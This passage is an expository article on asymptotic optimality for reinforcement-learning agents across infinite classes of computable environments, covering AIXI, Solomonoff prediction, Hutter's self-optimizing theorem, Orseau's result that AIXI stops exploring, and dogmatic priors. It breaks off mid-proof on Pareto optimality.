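# Agents that are asymptotically optimal across infinite classes of environments or tests

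## What does it mean for one agent to do well in infinitely many environments?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. An agent acts, its environment responds, and a number called the reward measures how well the agent is doing. Most of the theory assumes the environment has a limited number of states that the agent can observe in full and revisit as often as it needs. General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions. The agent may be unable to observe most of what matters, the rules may change after a million steps, and the same situation may never occur twice.

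Suppose a single agent is put into any environment that a computer program could simulate, without being told which one. Will it eventually act as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start? The question grew out of Marcus Hutter's work on AIXI, an idealised agent he introduced in 2000 that plans under uncertainty about which computable environment it faces. The answer depends heavily on what "eventually" and "as well as" mean. Under some definitions, no agent can succeed, and changing how patient the agent is can make an achievable goal impossible.

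### Agents, environments and tests

At each time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and network packets, its observations are the data from its cameras and sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

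A policy is a rule for choosing an action given any possible history. It is deterministic if it gives one action and stochastic if it gives a probability for each action. For most purposes, the agent is its policy. An environment is a rule that gives the next observation and reward, or their probabilities, for every history and action.

One fixed policy could suit every environment because it takes the whole history as its input, and histories from different environments look different. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that a single function can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. The policy is a fixed rule for turning experience into action, so it already includes the agent's learning.

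Leike acknowledges a limitation of the model, which treats the agent as separate from its environment and able to affect it only through its actions. This is accurate for a program playing chess but not for a machine whose own hardware is part of the world it acts on, and the theory of that kind of agent is much less developed.

The same policy has to succeed in every environment in some class, usually the class of all computable environments. An environment is computable if some program can calculate its outputs or their probabilities. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defend this choice with the Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can compute anything people would intuitively call computable. If the thesis holds for physics too, the universe is computable, perhaps with added random noise, and the computable environments are the largest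 class of interest. Leike adds that quantum mechanics and general relativity, in their current form, are computable theories, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. These points argue for a class broad enough to leave nothing out, but they don't show that a useful agent needs to cope with every strange environment a program could produce, and much of the later difficulty comes from the strange ones.

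Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the computable environments are countable, meaning they can be matched with the whole numbers even though there are infinitely many of them. This also makes it possible to assign each one a positive probability.

An environment with rewards is a test. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the environment determines when the agent receives reward, so fully specifying an environment is enough to test an agent in a particular way. A paper by Cohen, Catt and Hutter describes an environment that tests arithmetic. It shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current step, and 0 otherwise. Another environment is a chess opponent, and another rewards the agent for predicting tosses of a coin with a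 hidden bias.

An infinite class of environments is therefore an infinite family of tests. These tests are harsher than ordinary exams because they never restart and come without instructions, so the agent has to discover what earns reward. One way to mark them is to combine the results into a single figure, as Legg and Hutter do with what is now called the Legg–Hutter score. The other is to require the agent to pass every test, as all versions of asymptotic optimality do.

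### Value and the effective horizon

To say what a pass is, one needs a measure of how well a policy is doing. The plain sum of all future rewards will not work, because it can be infinite for good and mediocre policies alike. The standard remedy is discounting. Each step k receives a weight γₖ, and the weights of all steps add up to a finite number. Write Γₜ for the total weight of step t and everything after it. The value of policy π in environment ν, given the history h before step t, is then

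V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …),

where E stands for the expectation over everything that may happen from here on if the agent follows π. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value. A value of 1 means full reward at every future step that carries weight. The optimal value V⋆(ν, h) is the highest value that any policy can reach in ν from the history h.

Without the factor 1/Γₜ, every policy would look optimal in the limit, as Cohen and colleagues observe. The discounted sum can never exceed Γₜ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. With weights γₖ = 0.9ᵏ, for example, the total weight left at step 100 is already below 0.0003, so an agent that earns nothing from that step onwards would trail a perfect agent by less than 0.0003, and by even less at later steps. After dividing by Γₜ, a policy that earns nothing where full reward is available has a gap of 1 at every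 step.

Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter solve the same problem differently in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They divide the policy's unscaled value by the optimal unscaled value and require this ratio to go to 1. The ratio can disagree with the difference between normalised values. If the best obtainable reward in an environment shrinks towards zero and a policy always collects half of it, the ratio stays at one half while the difference goes to zero. Most later work uses the difference.

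Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent looks. The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps k that carries all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight, so that Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε. What happens after those k steps can change the value by at most ε.

With geometric discounting at 0.9, the fraction of weight left after k steps is 0.9ᵏ, whatever the agent's age. This falls below 0.01 at k = 44, so 99% of the remaining weight always lies within the next 44 steps. Lattimore and Hutter use the weights γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)) instead. The total weight from step t onward is then Γₜ = 1/t, and the fraction left after k more steps is t/(t+k), which falls to 0.01 only when k = 99t. To cover 99% of the remaining weight, the agent has to look 990 steps ahead at step 10 and 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. Half the remaining weight lies within the next t steps, so by that measure the agent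 always looks ahead about as far as it has already lived. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* sets out the general pattern, in which geometric weights give a constant horizon and weights that fall off as a power of k give a horizon that grows in proportion to age. Leike lists an intermediate case, a discount function whose horizon grows roughly with the square root of t.

The choice of discounting affects which policy is best, so "optimal" always means optimal for the given discounting. Suppose an agent must choose between a single reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at every step for ever, starting after 100 steps with no reward. Under geometric discounting at 0.9, the immediate reward is worth 0.1 and the endless stream about 0.00003, so the optimal policy takes the immediate reward. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), for an agent at step 100, the immediate reward is worth about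 0.01 and the endless stream about 0.5, so the optimal policy waits.

Lattimore and Hutter give two reasons to look beyond geometric discounting. The first is that people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older, and a theory of agents should allow for that. The second, more important reason is that whether an asymptotically optimal agent exists at all depends critically on how the horizon grows.

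### Ways of closing the gap

An uninformed agent can't be expected to act optimally from the first step. It needs time to learn, and, as John Aslanides explains in *AIXIjs* (2017), how much time depends on the environment. No single deadline works for the whole class, because for any deadline the class contains two environments that look identical until it has passed and then differ. The definitions therefore concern the agent's performance in the limit. Let Δₜ be the gap V⋆(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h) at step t, where h is the history the agent has produced in ν by then. The gap always lies in [0, 1], and the definitions differ in how it must vanish.

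| Notion | What has to hold in every environment of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Δₜ → 0 with probability 1 |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | (Δ₁ + … + Δₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1 |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | E(Δₜ) → 0 |
| Asymptotic optimality in probability | for every ε > 0, the probability that Δₜ > ε goes to 0 |
| Strong asymptotic ε-optimality | with probability 1, the upper limit of Δₜ is at most ε |

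Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak versions for deterministic environments. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) presented them alongside the versions in mean and in probability in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Kim and Lee (2026) use a relaxation, the ε-version, in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. It allows the agent to keep losing a little forever, provided the loss settles at or below a tolerance ε fixed in advance. In every version, the probabilities are over the histories that the policy itself generates. Hutter's older self-optimizing property also covers histories that the policy did not produce, and is much harder to satisfy.

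Strong asymptotic optimality implies all the others. If the gap goes to zero, so does its running average, and because the gap never exceeds 1, its expectation goes to zero too. The versions in mean and in probability are equivalent. If the expected gap is small, the gap can only rarely be large. Conversely, if the gap rarely exceeds ε, its expectation is at most ε plus the small probability that it does.

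A two-armed bandit shows how weak optimality differs from the other kinds. In a bandit, the agent receives no observations, and its reward depends only on which of several levers, or arms, it pulls. Here the better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0. Leike and colleagues consider an agent that pulls the better arm at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it pulls the worse one. Rewards are discounted geometrically, with a discount factor of 0.9.

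At each of those steps the agent gives up a reward that carries a tenth of the remaining weight, so the gap is at least 0.1. This happens infinitely often, so the gap does not go to zero and strong optimality fails. The example is deterministic, so the expected gap equals the actual gap, and optimality in mean fails as well.

The average gap, however, tends to zero. Each bad pull lowers the agent's value by 0.1 at the pull itself, 0.09 one step earlier, 0.081 two steps earlier, and so on, so it adds at most 1 to the running total of the gaps. The first million steps contain 20 bad pulls, so the average gap over those steps is about 0.00002, and it keeps falling. In this environment the agent therefore meets the condition for weak optimality. It also meets the ε-condition for ε = 0.1, but for no smaller ε.

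A change to the bandit example gives the opposite case, an agent that is optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. At each step 2ⁿ, the agent commits with probability 1/n to pulling the worse arm until step 2ⁿ⁺¹, and otherwise it pulls the better arm. As n grows, the chance of being in a bad stretch goes to zero, and so does the expected gap, which makes the agent optimal in mean. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and the draws are independent, so with probability 1 the agent goes through infinitely many bad stretches. Each stretch takes up half of all steps so far, so the average gap at its end is near one half or higher, and weak optimality fails. Neither notion implies the other, since weak optimality limits the share of time that mistakes take up, while optimality in mean limits their probability.

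Weak optimality may be too lenient, since it allows an agent to make arbitrarily bad errors infinitely often if they are sparse enough. Lattimore and Hutter concede that the definition is somewhat arbitrary. It requires the number of serious errors up to step n to grow more slowly than n, but one could require it to grow more slowly than log n. They argue that an agent must keep making some serious errors forever to find out which environment it is in, because an unexplored option can always become good later. They chose the weakest condition of this form that still made sense to them, and even that proved too strong for some discount functions. Unlike weak optimality, the ε-condition allows a small loss at every step but forbids large losses after some point.

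### The optimum moves with the agent

All of these definitions compare the agent with the best that any agent could do from its present history, not with the best it could have done from the beginning.

Suppose an environment has two actions, left and right. An agent whose first action is left receives a reward of 0 for ever, and one whose first action is right receives a reward of 1 for ever. Going left forfeits all reward, but from step 2 onwards the optimal value and the agent's value are both 0. The gap between them is therefore 0, and the agent is acting optimally by every definition in the table. A trap, meaning a situation of low reward that no later action can undo, closes the gap by lowering the optimal value to the agent's own.

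Measuring from the start instead would make success impossible. Swapping the two actions gives another computable environment, in which going left is correct. An agent that knows nothing cannot tell the two environments apart before its first action, and no policy does well in both. Lattimore and Hutter, who describe such a "hell" state, regard the problem as an unavoidable consequence of learning where mistakes can be permanent. The definitions therefore measure only what the agent can still affect, and an agent can still suffer severe losses on the way to meeting them.

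An agent can also waste its first million steps and still count as asymptotically optimal, because no finite stretch of time affects a limit. In Leike's words, the agent "can be arbitrarily lazy". The guarantee therefore puts no bound on how soon the agent will perform well.

### Spreading belief over infinitely many environments

Most agents proposed for this problem are Bayesian. Such an agent starts with a prior, which gives each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. The weights cannot all be equal, because adding the same positive number infinitely many times gives infinity.

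The agent combines the whole class into one average environment, the Bayesian mixture ξ. If ν(h) is the probability that ν produces the observations and rewards in the history h, given the actions in it, then

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h),

with the sum running over all environments in the class. As experience comes in, the agent moves weight towards the environments that predicted it well. The new weight, called the posterior, is

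w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h).

Suppose the class contains two environments, each with a single lever. The lever pays with probability 2/3 in the first environment and 1/3 in the second, and the agent gives each environment a prior of 1/2. The mixture ξ then predicts a payment with probability 1/2. The posterior of the first environment rises to 2/3 after one payment and 4/5 after two. If an environment is deterministic, a single wrong prediction reduces its posterior to zero. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the environments, weighted by the posterior. The agent can therefore plan in ξ as if it were one known environment.

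Weighting infinitely many environments requires some principle, and Hutter uses simplicity. Each environment gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a 20-bit program gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that needs 10 bits. The sum of the weights is finite because the programs belong to a code in which no program is the beginning of another. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture that these weights define. K, and therefore the weights, depend on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs.

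Leike and colleagues note that as even a successful agent updates, its posterior generally concentrates on environments that are *indistinguishable* from the true one, not on the true one alone. If the agent explores too little, these may include environments that match the true one on everything it has tried and differ on everything it has not. The agent can then predict its own future perfectly and still miss a better policy.

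None of the definitions of asymptotic optimality mentions a prior. An agent that initially gives the true environment a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ must still come to act optimally there. Leike considers this independence from the prior the main merit of asymptotic optimality, and calls asymptotic optimality the only objective, nontrivial notion of optimality for the general problem.

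## What did Hutter prove about his universal agent AIXI?

AIXI extends Ray Solomonoff's prediction method from the 1960s to agents that act. Solomonoff's method gives a single predictor that succeeds on every computable source. Much less of this success carries over when the agent's choices affect what it sees.

### One predictor for every computable source

A source emits an endless sequence of bits, and before each bit a predictor gives the probability that it will be a 0. The bits follow some computable probability distribution μ, which the predictor does not know. Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture ξ like the one over environments, but without actions. Each computable source has the weight 2⁻ᴷ in it. Let Sₜ be the expected squared difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give for bit t. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

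S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ).

If the source has a 100-bit program, the expected squared errors over the infinite sequence add up to at most 35. The expected squared error can therefore be 0.01 or more on at most about 3,500 steps, and it must go to zero.

In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) identifies the key step of the proof. For any predictor ξ and true source μ, the errors over the first n bits add up to at most half the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)), where x is those n bits. Solomonoff's mixture contains μ with weight 2⁻ᴷ, so ξ(x) is at least 2⁻ᴷ · μ(x). The ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is then at most 2ᴷ and its logarithm at most K · ln 2, however long the sequence. The proof requires only that the true source have positive weight, and the choice of weights affects only the size of the bound.

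*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that makes no assumption about the source. It measures a predictor by its log loss, the sum of log(1/q) over all steps, where q is the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. If a mixture gives some predictor the weight w, the mixture's loss exceeds that predictor's loss by at most log(1/w). For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is 100 bits in total on every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses. When the universal predictor also has access to background information, another predictor can beat it by more than a fixed constant only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains further information about the data. However, no program can compute the universal mixture, and any computable predictor can lose without limit to a rival that confidently predicts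 the opposite.

Prediction is easy in one respect, because the guesses do not affect the sequence and the predictor can therefore test every hypothesis against each new bit.

### From prediction to action

An agent that knows its environment can find the best action by looking ahead through all possible futures. Hutter kept this calculation and put the mixture ξ in place of the known environment. The highest value that any policy can reach in ξ from the history h is

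V⋆(ξ, h) = maxₐ Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) · [γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V⋆(ξ, haor)] / Γₜ,

where the sum runs over all observations o and rewards r that could follow the action a. AIXI is the policy that always takes an action attaining this maximum, with ξ the mixture of all computable environments under the weights 2⁻ᴷ. (Hutter's class also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, which makes ξ a member of its own class.)

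The term V⋆(ξ, haor) stands for the best the agent could do after seeing o and r and updating its beliefs. An action with a poor immediate reward can therefore be best if its result would improve later choices. AIXI has no other reason to explore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. They also state that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the prior as weights. This is true by definition and does not show how well AIXI does in any particular environment.

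Part of Solomonoff's result also holds for AIXI. With AIXI's policy fixed, the agent and environment together generate a single sequence, and the true environment still has positive weight in the mixture. AIXI's predictions of what follows its own actions therefore converge to the true probabilities. *The New AI* describes this result as the analogue of passive prediction.

An agent's forecasts for actions it never takes need not improve. Suppose that in two environments the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while the right lever always gives 1 in the first and 0 in the second. An agent assigns each environment a weight of 1/2 and pulls only the left lever. Its history has the same probability in both environments, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 1/2. After a million perfect forecasts for the left lever, the agent still considers rewards of 1 and 0 equally likely for the right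 one.

Even an agent that explores can also learn far more slowly than a predictor. Legg gives the example of an environment with many buttons, only one of which gives a reward. With 1,024 buttons, specifying the right one takes 10 bits, and 10 more bits of complexity would raise Solomonoff's bound on prediction error by only 3.5. But an agent that tries the buttons one by one makes about 500 wrong presses on average, and no general agent can do better. If specifying the button takes K bits, the number of wrong presses grows in proportion to 2ᴷ, whereas Solomonoff's bound grows in proportion to K.

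### The self-optimizing theorem

Fast learning is ruled out in general, so the remaining hope was success in the limit. In 2002 Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* considered mixtures over any countable class of environments, with any positive weights. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value in the mixture. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for the class, then the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

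The proof compares weighted sums of value gaps. Let p be the policy that we assume to be self-optimizing, b the Bayes-optimal policy, and D(π, ν) the gap between the optimal value in ν and the value of π there. The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the environments, and b has the highest such average. Its weighted average gap is therefore the lowest:

Σ w(ν) · D(b, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · D(p, ν).

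No gap is negative, so no single term on the left can exceed the whole sum on the right. For the true environment μ this gives

D(b, μ) ≤ (1/w(μ)) · Σ w(ν) · D(p, ν).

If μ has a weight of 0.001 and the sum has fallen to 0.00001, then b is within 0.01 of the optimum.

The sum also goes to zero when it has infinitely many terms. For any ε > 0, some finite set of environments carries all but at most ε of the weight. The environments outside this set contribute at most ε to the sum, because no gap exceeds 1. In each environment in the set, the gap of p eventually falls below ε, so from some step on the whole sum is at most 2ε.

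This argument works unchanged for average reward over a lifetime fixed in advance. For discounted value, the comparison starts again from each history, and the weights are posteriors that change with experience, so the factor 1/w(μ | h) might grow without limit. Hutter rules this out with the ratio w(μ)/w(μ | h), which equals ξ(h)/μ(h). When μ is the true environment, the expected value of this ratio at the next step is never higher than its current value. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive level. The chance that this weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100.

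The self-optimizing property covers histories that a policy did not produce because the proof compares p and b on the same history, one that comes from b's actions. Those actions are hard to characterise in advance, so one usually has to show that p's gap vanishes after any sequence of actions.

### Which classes admit such a policy

No agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. For average reward, this follows from the earlier pair of environments with left and right swapped, which Legg, following Hutter's book, presents as a choice between two unmarked doors. An agent that opens the left door with probability q has an expected average reward of q in one environment and 1 − q in the other, while the optimum is 1 in both. The two shortfalls add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more, however long the agent lives.

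The example shows no conflict for future value, because even the wrong door closes the gap, but a small change brings the conflict back. In the changed example there is only one door, and the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step while it waits in front of it. Behind the door, the reward is 1 forever in the first environment and 0 forever in the second.

The history in which the agent has only waited looks the same in both environments. Let q be the expected share of the remaining discount weight that falls after the policy opens the door. In the first environment, the optimal value is 1 and the policy's value is (1 + q)/2. In the second, the optimal value is 1/2 and the policy's value is (1 − q)/2. The gaps are (1 − q)/2 and q/2, which add up to 1/2 however long the agent has waited, so no policy can make both shrink to zero. An agent that opens the door at step 1 would count as strongly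 asymptotically optimal in both environments, because it never produces this history, but it is not self-optimizing.

Both environments are computable, so every class that contains all computable environments has the same problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* accordingly states that no universal model, including AIXI, can be self-optimizing in general. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) claims only that "a variant" of AIXI is self-optimizing. Such a variant is Bayes-optimal for a smaller class of environments and starts with the information that its environment belongs to that class. The theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI itself, even in an environment from the smaller class, because AIXI's mixture still gives weight to all the environments outside that class.

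Hutter's main positive example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the last observation, called the state, and the last action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no mistake is permanent. For a lifetime of m steps, Hutter's policy acts at random for about m²ᐟ³ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the optimal policy for those estimates. In a lifetime of a million steps, it explores for 10,000, or 1% of the total, and the errors in its estimates are also of the order of 1%, up to constants that depend on the environment.

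With discounting, the result requires γₖ₊₁/γₖ to go to 1, so that the effective horizon grows without limit. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), ten steps of exploration starting at step 1,000 use up about 1% of the remaining weight, and this share keeps shrinking at later steps. Under geometric discounting at 0.9, ten steps use up about 65% of the remaining weight whenever they occur.

Many familiar problems fall within this class. Legg shows that bandits and classification tasks are ergodic Markov decision processes, and that a repeated game becomes a bandit if one treats all the moves of an episode as a single action.

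Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for a condition defined without reference to states, and measure success by long-run average reward. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still reach the best upper limit of average reward. For a countable class of such environments, one policy can come arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, though its average may drop in between.

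To stay close to optimal, the agent must also be able to recover quickly from mistakes. Suppose one agent makes k possibly bad moves and then learns what the environment is, while another acts optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the first agent can catch up with the second apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. More exactly, for every ε > 0, the probability that the first agent falls short by more than d(k) + nε over the next n steps is at most φ(n), where d(k)/k goes to zero, the sum of all φ(n) is finite, and φ is the same for every history. Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments admits a self-optimizing policy. Value-stable environments include all finite ergodic Markov decision processes and some environments with infinitely many hidden states.

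One of their constructions is an endless row of levers. Lever 0 always gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and the agent can move up one lever at a time. If moving down takes the agent straight back to lever 0, the environment is value-stable. If the agent can only move down one lever at a time, undoing 1,000 moves takes another 1,000, and the environment is recoverable but not value-stable.

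Such a loss of reward can make learning impossible. In another of their examples, action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b gives 0, but in some environments it starts to give 2 after a run of b's longer than the number of a's so far. An agent that has taken a 1,000 times must take b 1,001 times in a row to find out, which lowers its average reward to about a half. One test is not enough, because for every number s the class has an environment where the higher reward becomes available only after s a's. An agent that keeps testing will therefore repeatedly lower its average to a half or less in the environment where b always gives 0, while an agent that stops testing will miss the reward of 2 in some other environment.

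Value-stability is sufficient but not necessary for a self-optimizing policy to exist. Removing the environment where b never yields reward leaves a class that has such a policy, although none of its environments is value-stable.

### Pareto optimality and a conjecture

Two further results from Hutter's 2002 paper hold for every class, so they apply to AIXI itself. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal because it has the highest value in the mixture, and any policy that improved on it in this way would have a higher one.

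Balanced Pareto optimality strengthens this. If another policy beats the Bayes-optimal one in some environments, it must lose at least as much in others, with gains and losses weighted by the prior. Under the weights 2⁻ᴷ, this protects performance in simple environments much better than in complex ones. A rival policy that gives up 0.01 in a single 20-bit environment could gain at most about 0.00001 in a 10-bit one. If it gives up 0.01 in the 10-bit environment instead, the limit on its gain in the 20-bit one is about 10, which has no effect when values lie between 0 and 1.

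*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) says that Pareto optimality and the self-optimizing theorem are important support for the claim that AIXI is universally optimal, but concedes that they do not remove all doubts. Legg had already noted that AIXI could be Pareto optimal even if every general agent performed poorly, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

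Hutter also made a stronger conjecture, reported by Lattimore and Hutter, that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. The two doors don't rule this out, since weak optimality compares values only from the agent's own history onwards. Researchers normally assumed that a Bayesian agent strikes the right balance between exploring and using what it knows. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

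## Why does AIXI fail to become optimal in every computable environment?

AIXI chooses its own actions, and if its experiments keep producing poor rewards, it sticks to actions with a reliable reward. Orseau used this weakness to prove that AIXI, like every other Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is fixed at the start, is not asymptotically optimal across all computable environments.

### A search that ends

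Orseau published the result in 2010 and returned to it in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Leike gives a version of the proof that starts from an environment μ with two actions, here called staying and searching. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 and changes nothing. Searching never finds anything in μ. A search at step t gives zero reward for a stretch that covers all but 1/t of the remaining discount weight, then returns the agent to the start. With a geometric discount factor of 0.9, a search at step 100 is followed by 44 steps without reward, and a search at step 1,000,000 by 132.

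Suppose AIXI kept searching in μ forever. Whenever it starts a search at step t, the value it will obtain is at most 1/t. Since AIXI's predictions about its own policy converge to the truth, its estimate of that value must also go to zero.

But the agent could always stay instead, and it must assign staying a positive value. The environment μ is deterministic and has predicted every observation correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ). Staying forever earns 0.5 per step in μ, so the agent must value it at w(μ)/2 or more. If w(μ) is 0.01, for example, the agent values staying at 0.005 or more. A search at step 1,000 brings at most 0.001. Once the error in the agent's estimates falls below 0.004, it ranks staying above searching. This contradicts the assumption that it searches forever, so there is a step t₀ after which it never searches again.

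The second half of the proof uses an environment ν that is identical to μ until t₀, but in which searching gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. AIXI's history in ν is the same as in μ, because it no longer searches and only searching would reveal the difference. It keeps receiving 0.5 when 1 is available, so the gap is 0.5 at every later step.

AIXI therefore fails under every notion of success defined so far. Its average gap tends to 0.5, so it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. The environment and the agent are both deterministic here, so the expected gap is also 0.5, and AIXI meets the ε-condition only for ε of 0.5 or more.

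The environment ν is computable because a program for it needs only the rules of μ and the number t₀. This holds even if no program can find t₀ by calculating what AIXI would do. The discount function, however, must be computable, because the environment uses it to calculate how long each barren stretch lasts.

Changing the prior changes t₀, and therefore ν, but such an environment exists for every prior that gives all computable environments positive weight. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

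### Why planning does not produce enough exploration

AIXI explores when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. But it can come to consider undiscovered opportunities so unlikely that looking for them no longer seems worth the lost reward.

A smaller class of environments illustrates this. In one environment, searching never gives a reward. In the others, one for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, every search from step k onwards gives a reward of 1. Suppose the agent gives the first environment a prior of 1/2 and the environment where rewards start at step k a prior of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, so that the priors add up to 1. If it searches at step 10 and finds nothing, it can rule out every starting step up to 10. The priors for all later starting steps add up to 2⁻¹¹, and after updating, the agent gives them a combined probability of about 0.001.

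Another search would therefore succeed with a probability of at most 0.001. A failed search would use up nearly all the weight that matters. Even at step 11, a search is worth less than 0.1, compared with 0.5 for staying, and searching compares even less favorably as t grows. While the agent stays, it sees nothing that would change these probabilities, so it never searches again. If the true starting step is 11, the agent loses half of the available reward forever.

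No choice of positive weights avoids this. The weights of the infinitely many starting steps sum to 1, so the combined weight of all steps later than k goes to zero as k grows. To guarantee success in every environment of the class, the agent would have to keep searching however improbable a discovery had become. Leike adds that single exploratory steps are not enough, because the better reward may lie at the end of a long path. An asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon.

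AIXI fails because of the data it collects, not because of how it learns from them. Leike infers this from the self-optimizing theorem. He notes that the theorem's original statement caused confusion because it left unclear which policy generates the history. If another policy explores the environments thoroughly enough, a Bayesian agent that receives the resulting history learns enough to act optimally from then on, but it may never collect such a history on its own.

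### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem applies to all priors, but the environment in which the agent fails is built to defeat that particular agent. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that with some priors, AIXI also fails in familiar problems such as bandits or sequence prediction, even though those priors give positive weight to every computable environment.

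Their main example is the dogmatic prior. It is built from any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever", and a world that behaves exactly as the agent's ordinary mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent departs from π, the reward drops to 0 permanently. The dogmatic prior puts most of its weight on this world and the rest on ξ.

Suppose the punishing world has a posterior weight of 0.9. If the agent departs from π, it expects no reward from that world and at most full reward from the other 0.1 of its belief, so departing is worth at most 0.1. If following π is worth 0.5, the agent follows π. As long as it does, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The agent therefore faces the same choice with the same beliefs at the next step, and it never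 tests whether departing would be punished.

The theorem states the condition exactly. For every computable policy π, every universal mixture ξ and every ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. After any history h that is consistent with π and satisfies

V(π, ξ, h) > ε,

the action that π prescribes is the only optimal action in ξ′.

In the proof, ξ′ combines the punishing world and the ordinary mixture in the proportion 1 to ε. The posterior weight of the punishing world then stays at 1/(1 + ε), and departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε = 1/9, the weight is 0.9 and the bound is 0.1. The agent is certain to follow π as long as π's value under the ordinary mixture is more than 1/9, or about 0.11. If that value falls to 0.05, the agent may depart from π because it has little reward to lose.

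Even in a task as simple as a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any lever with a nonzero expected reward. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, it can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them. AIXI is sure to avoid this problem in prediction only if it looks a single step ahead, because the prospect of losing later rewards then doesn't affect its choices.

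If ε is small enough, the prior determines nearly all of the behavior that affects AIXI's value. Discounting makes every step after the first few negligible. Only finitely many histories can occur in those first few steps, so ε can be set below the value of π after each of them. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's initial value is within that margin of the policy's in every environment.

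They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program in the prior starts with m random bits that determine at which steps the environment swaps the agent's two actions. All patterns of swapping are equally likely, so the agent expects the same result from either action at every step. Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, and the agent's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

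Hutter's positive result for ergodic Markov decision processes holds even for dogmatic priors. Leike points out that the growing horizon it requires is essential. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can stop the agent from exploring even though every mistake is reversible, because the prospect of a long enough period without reward deters the agent about as much as the prospect of never being rewarded again.

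### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves in only a few steps that every policy has this property.

Let π be any policy, and suppose a rival σ does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history h that both can produce. We can construct an environment that first reproduces the observations and rewards in h, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise.

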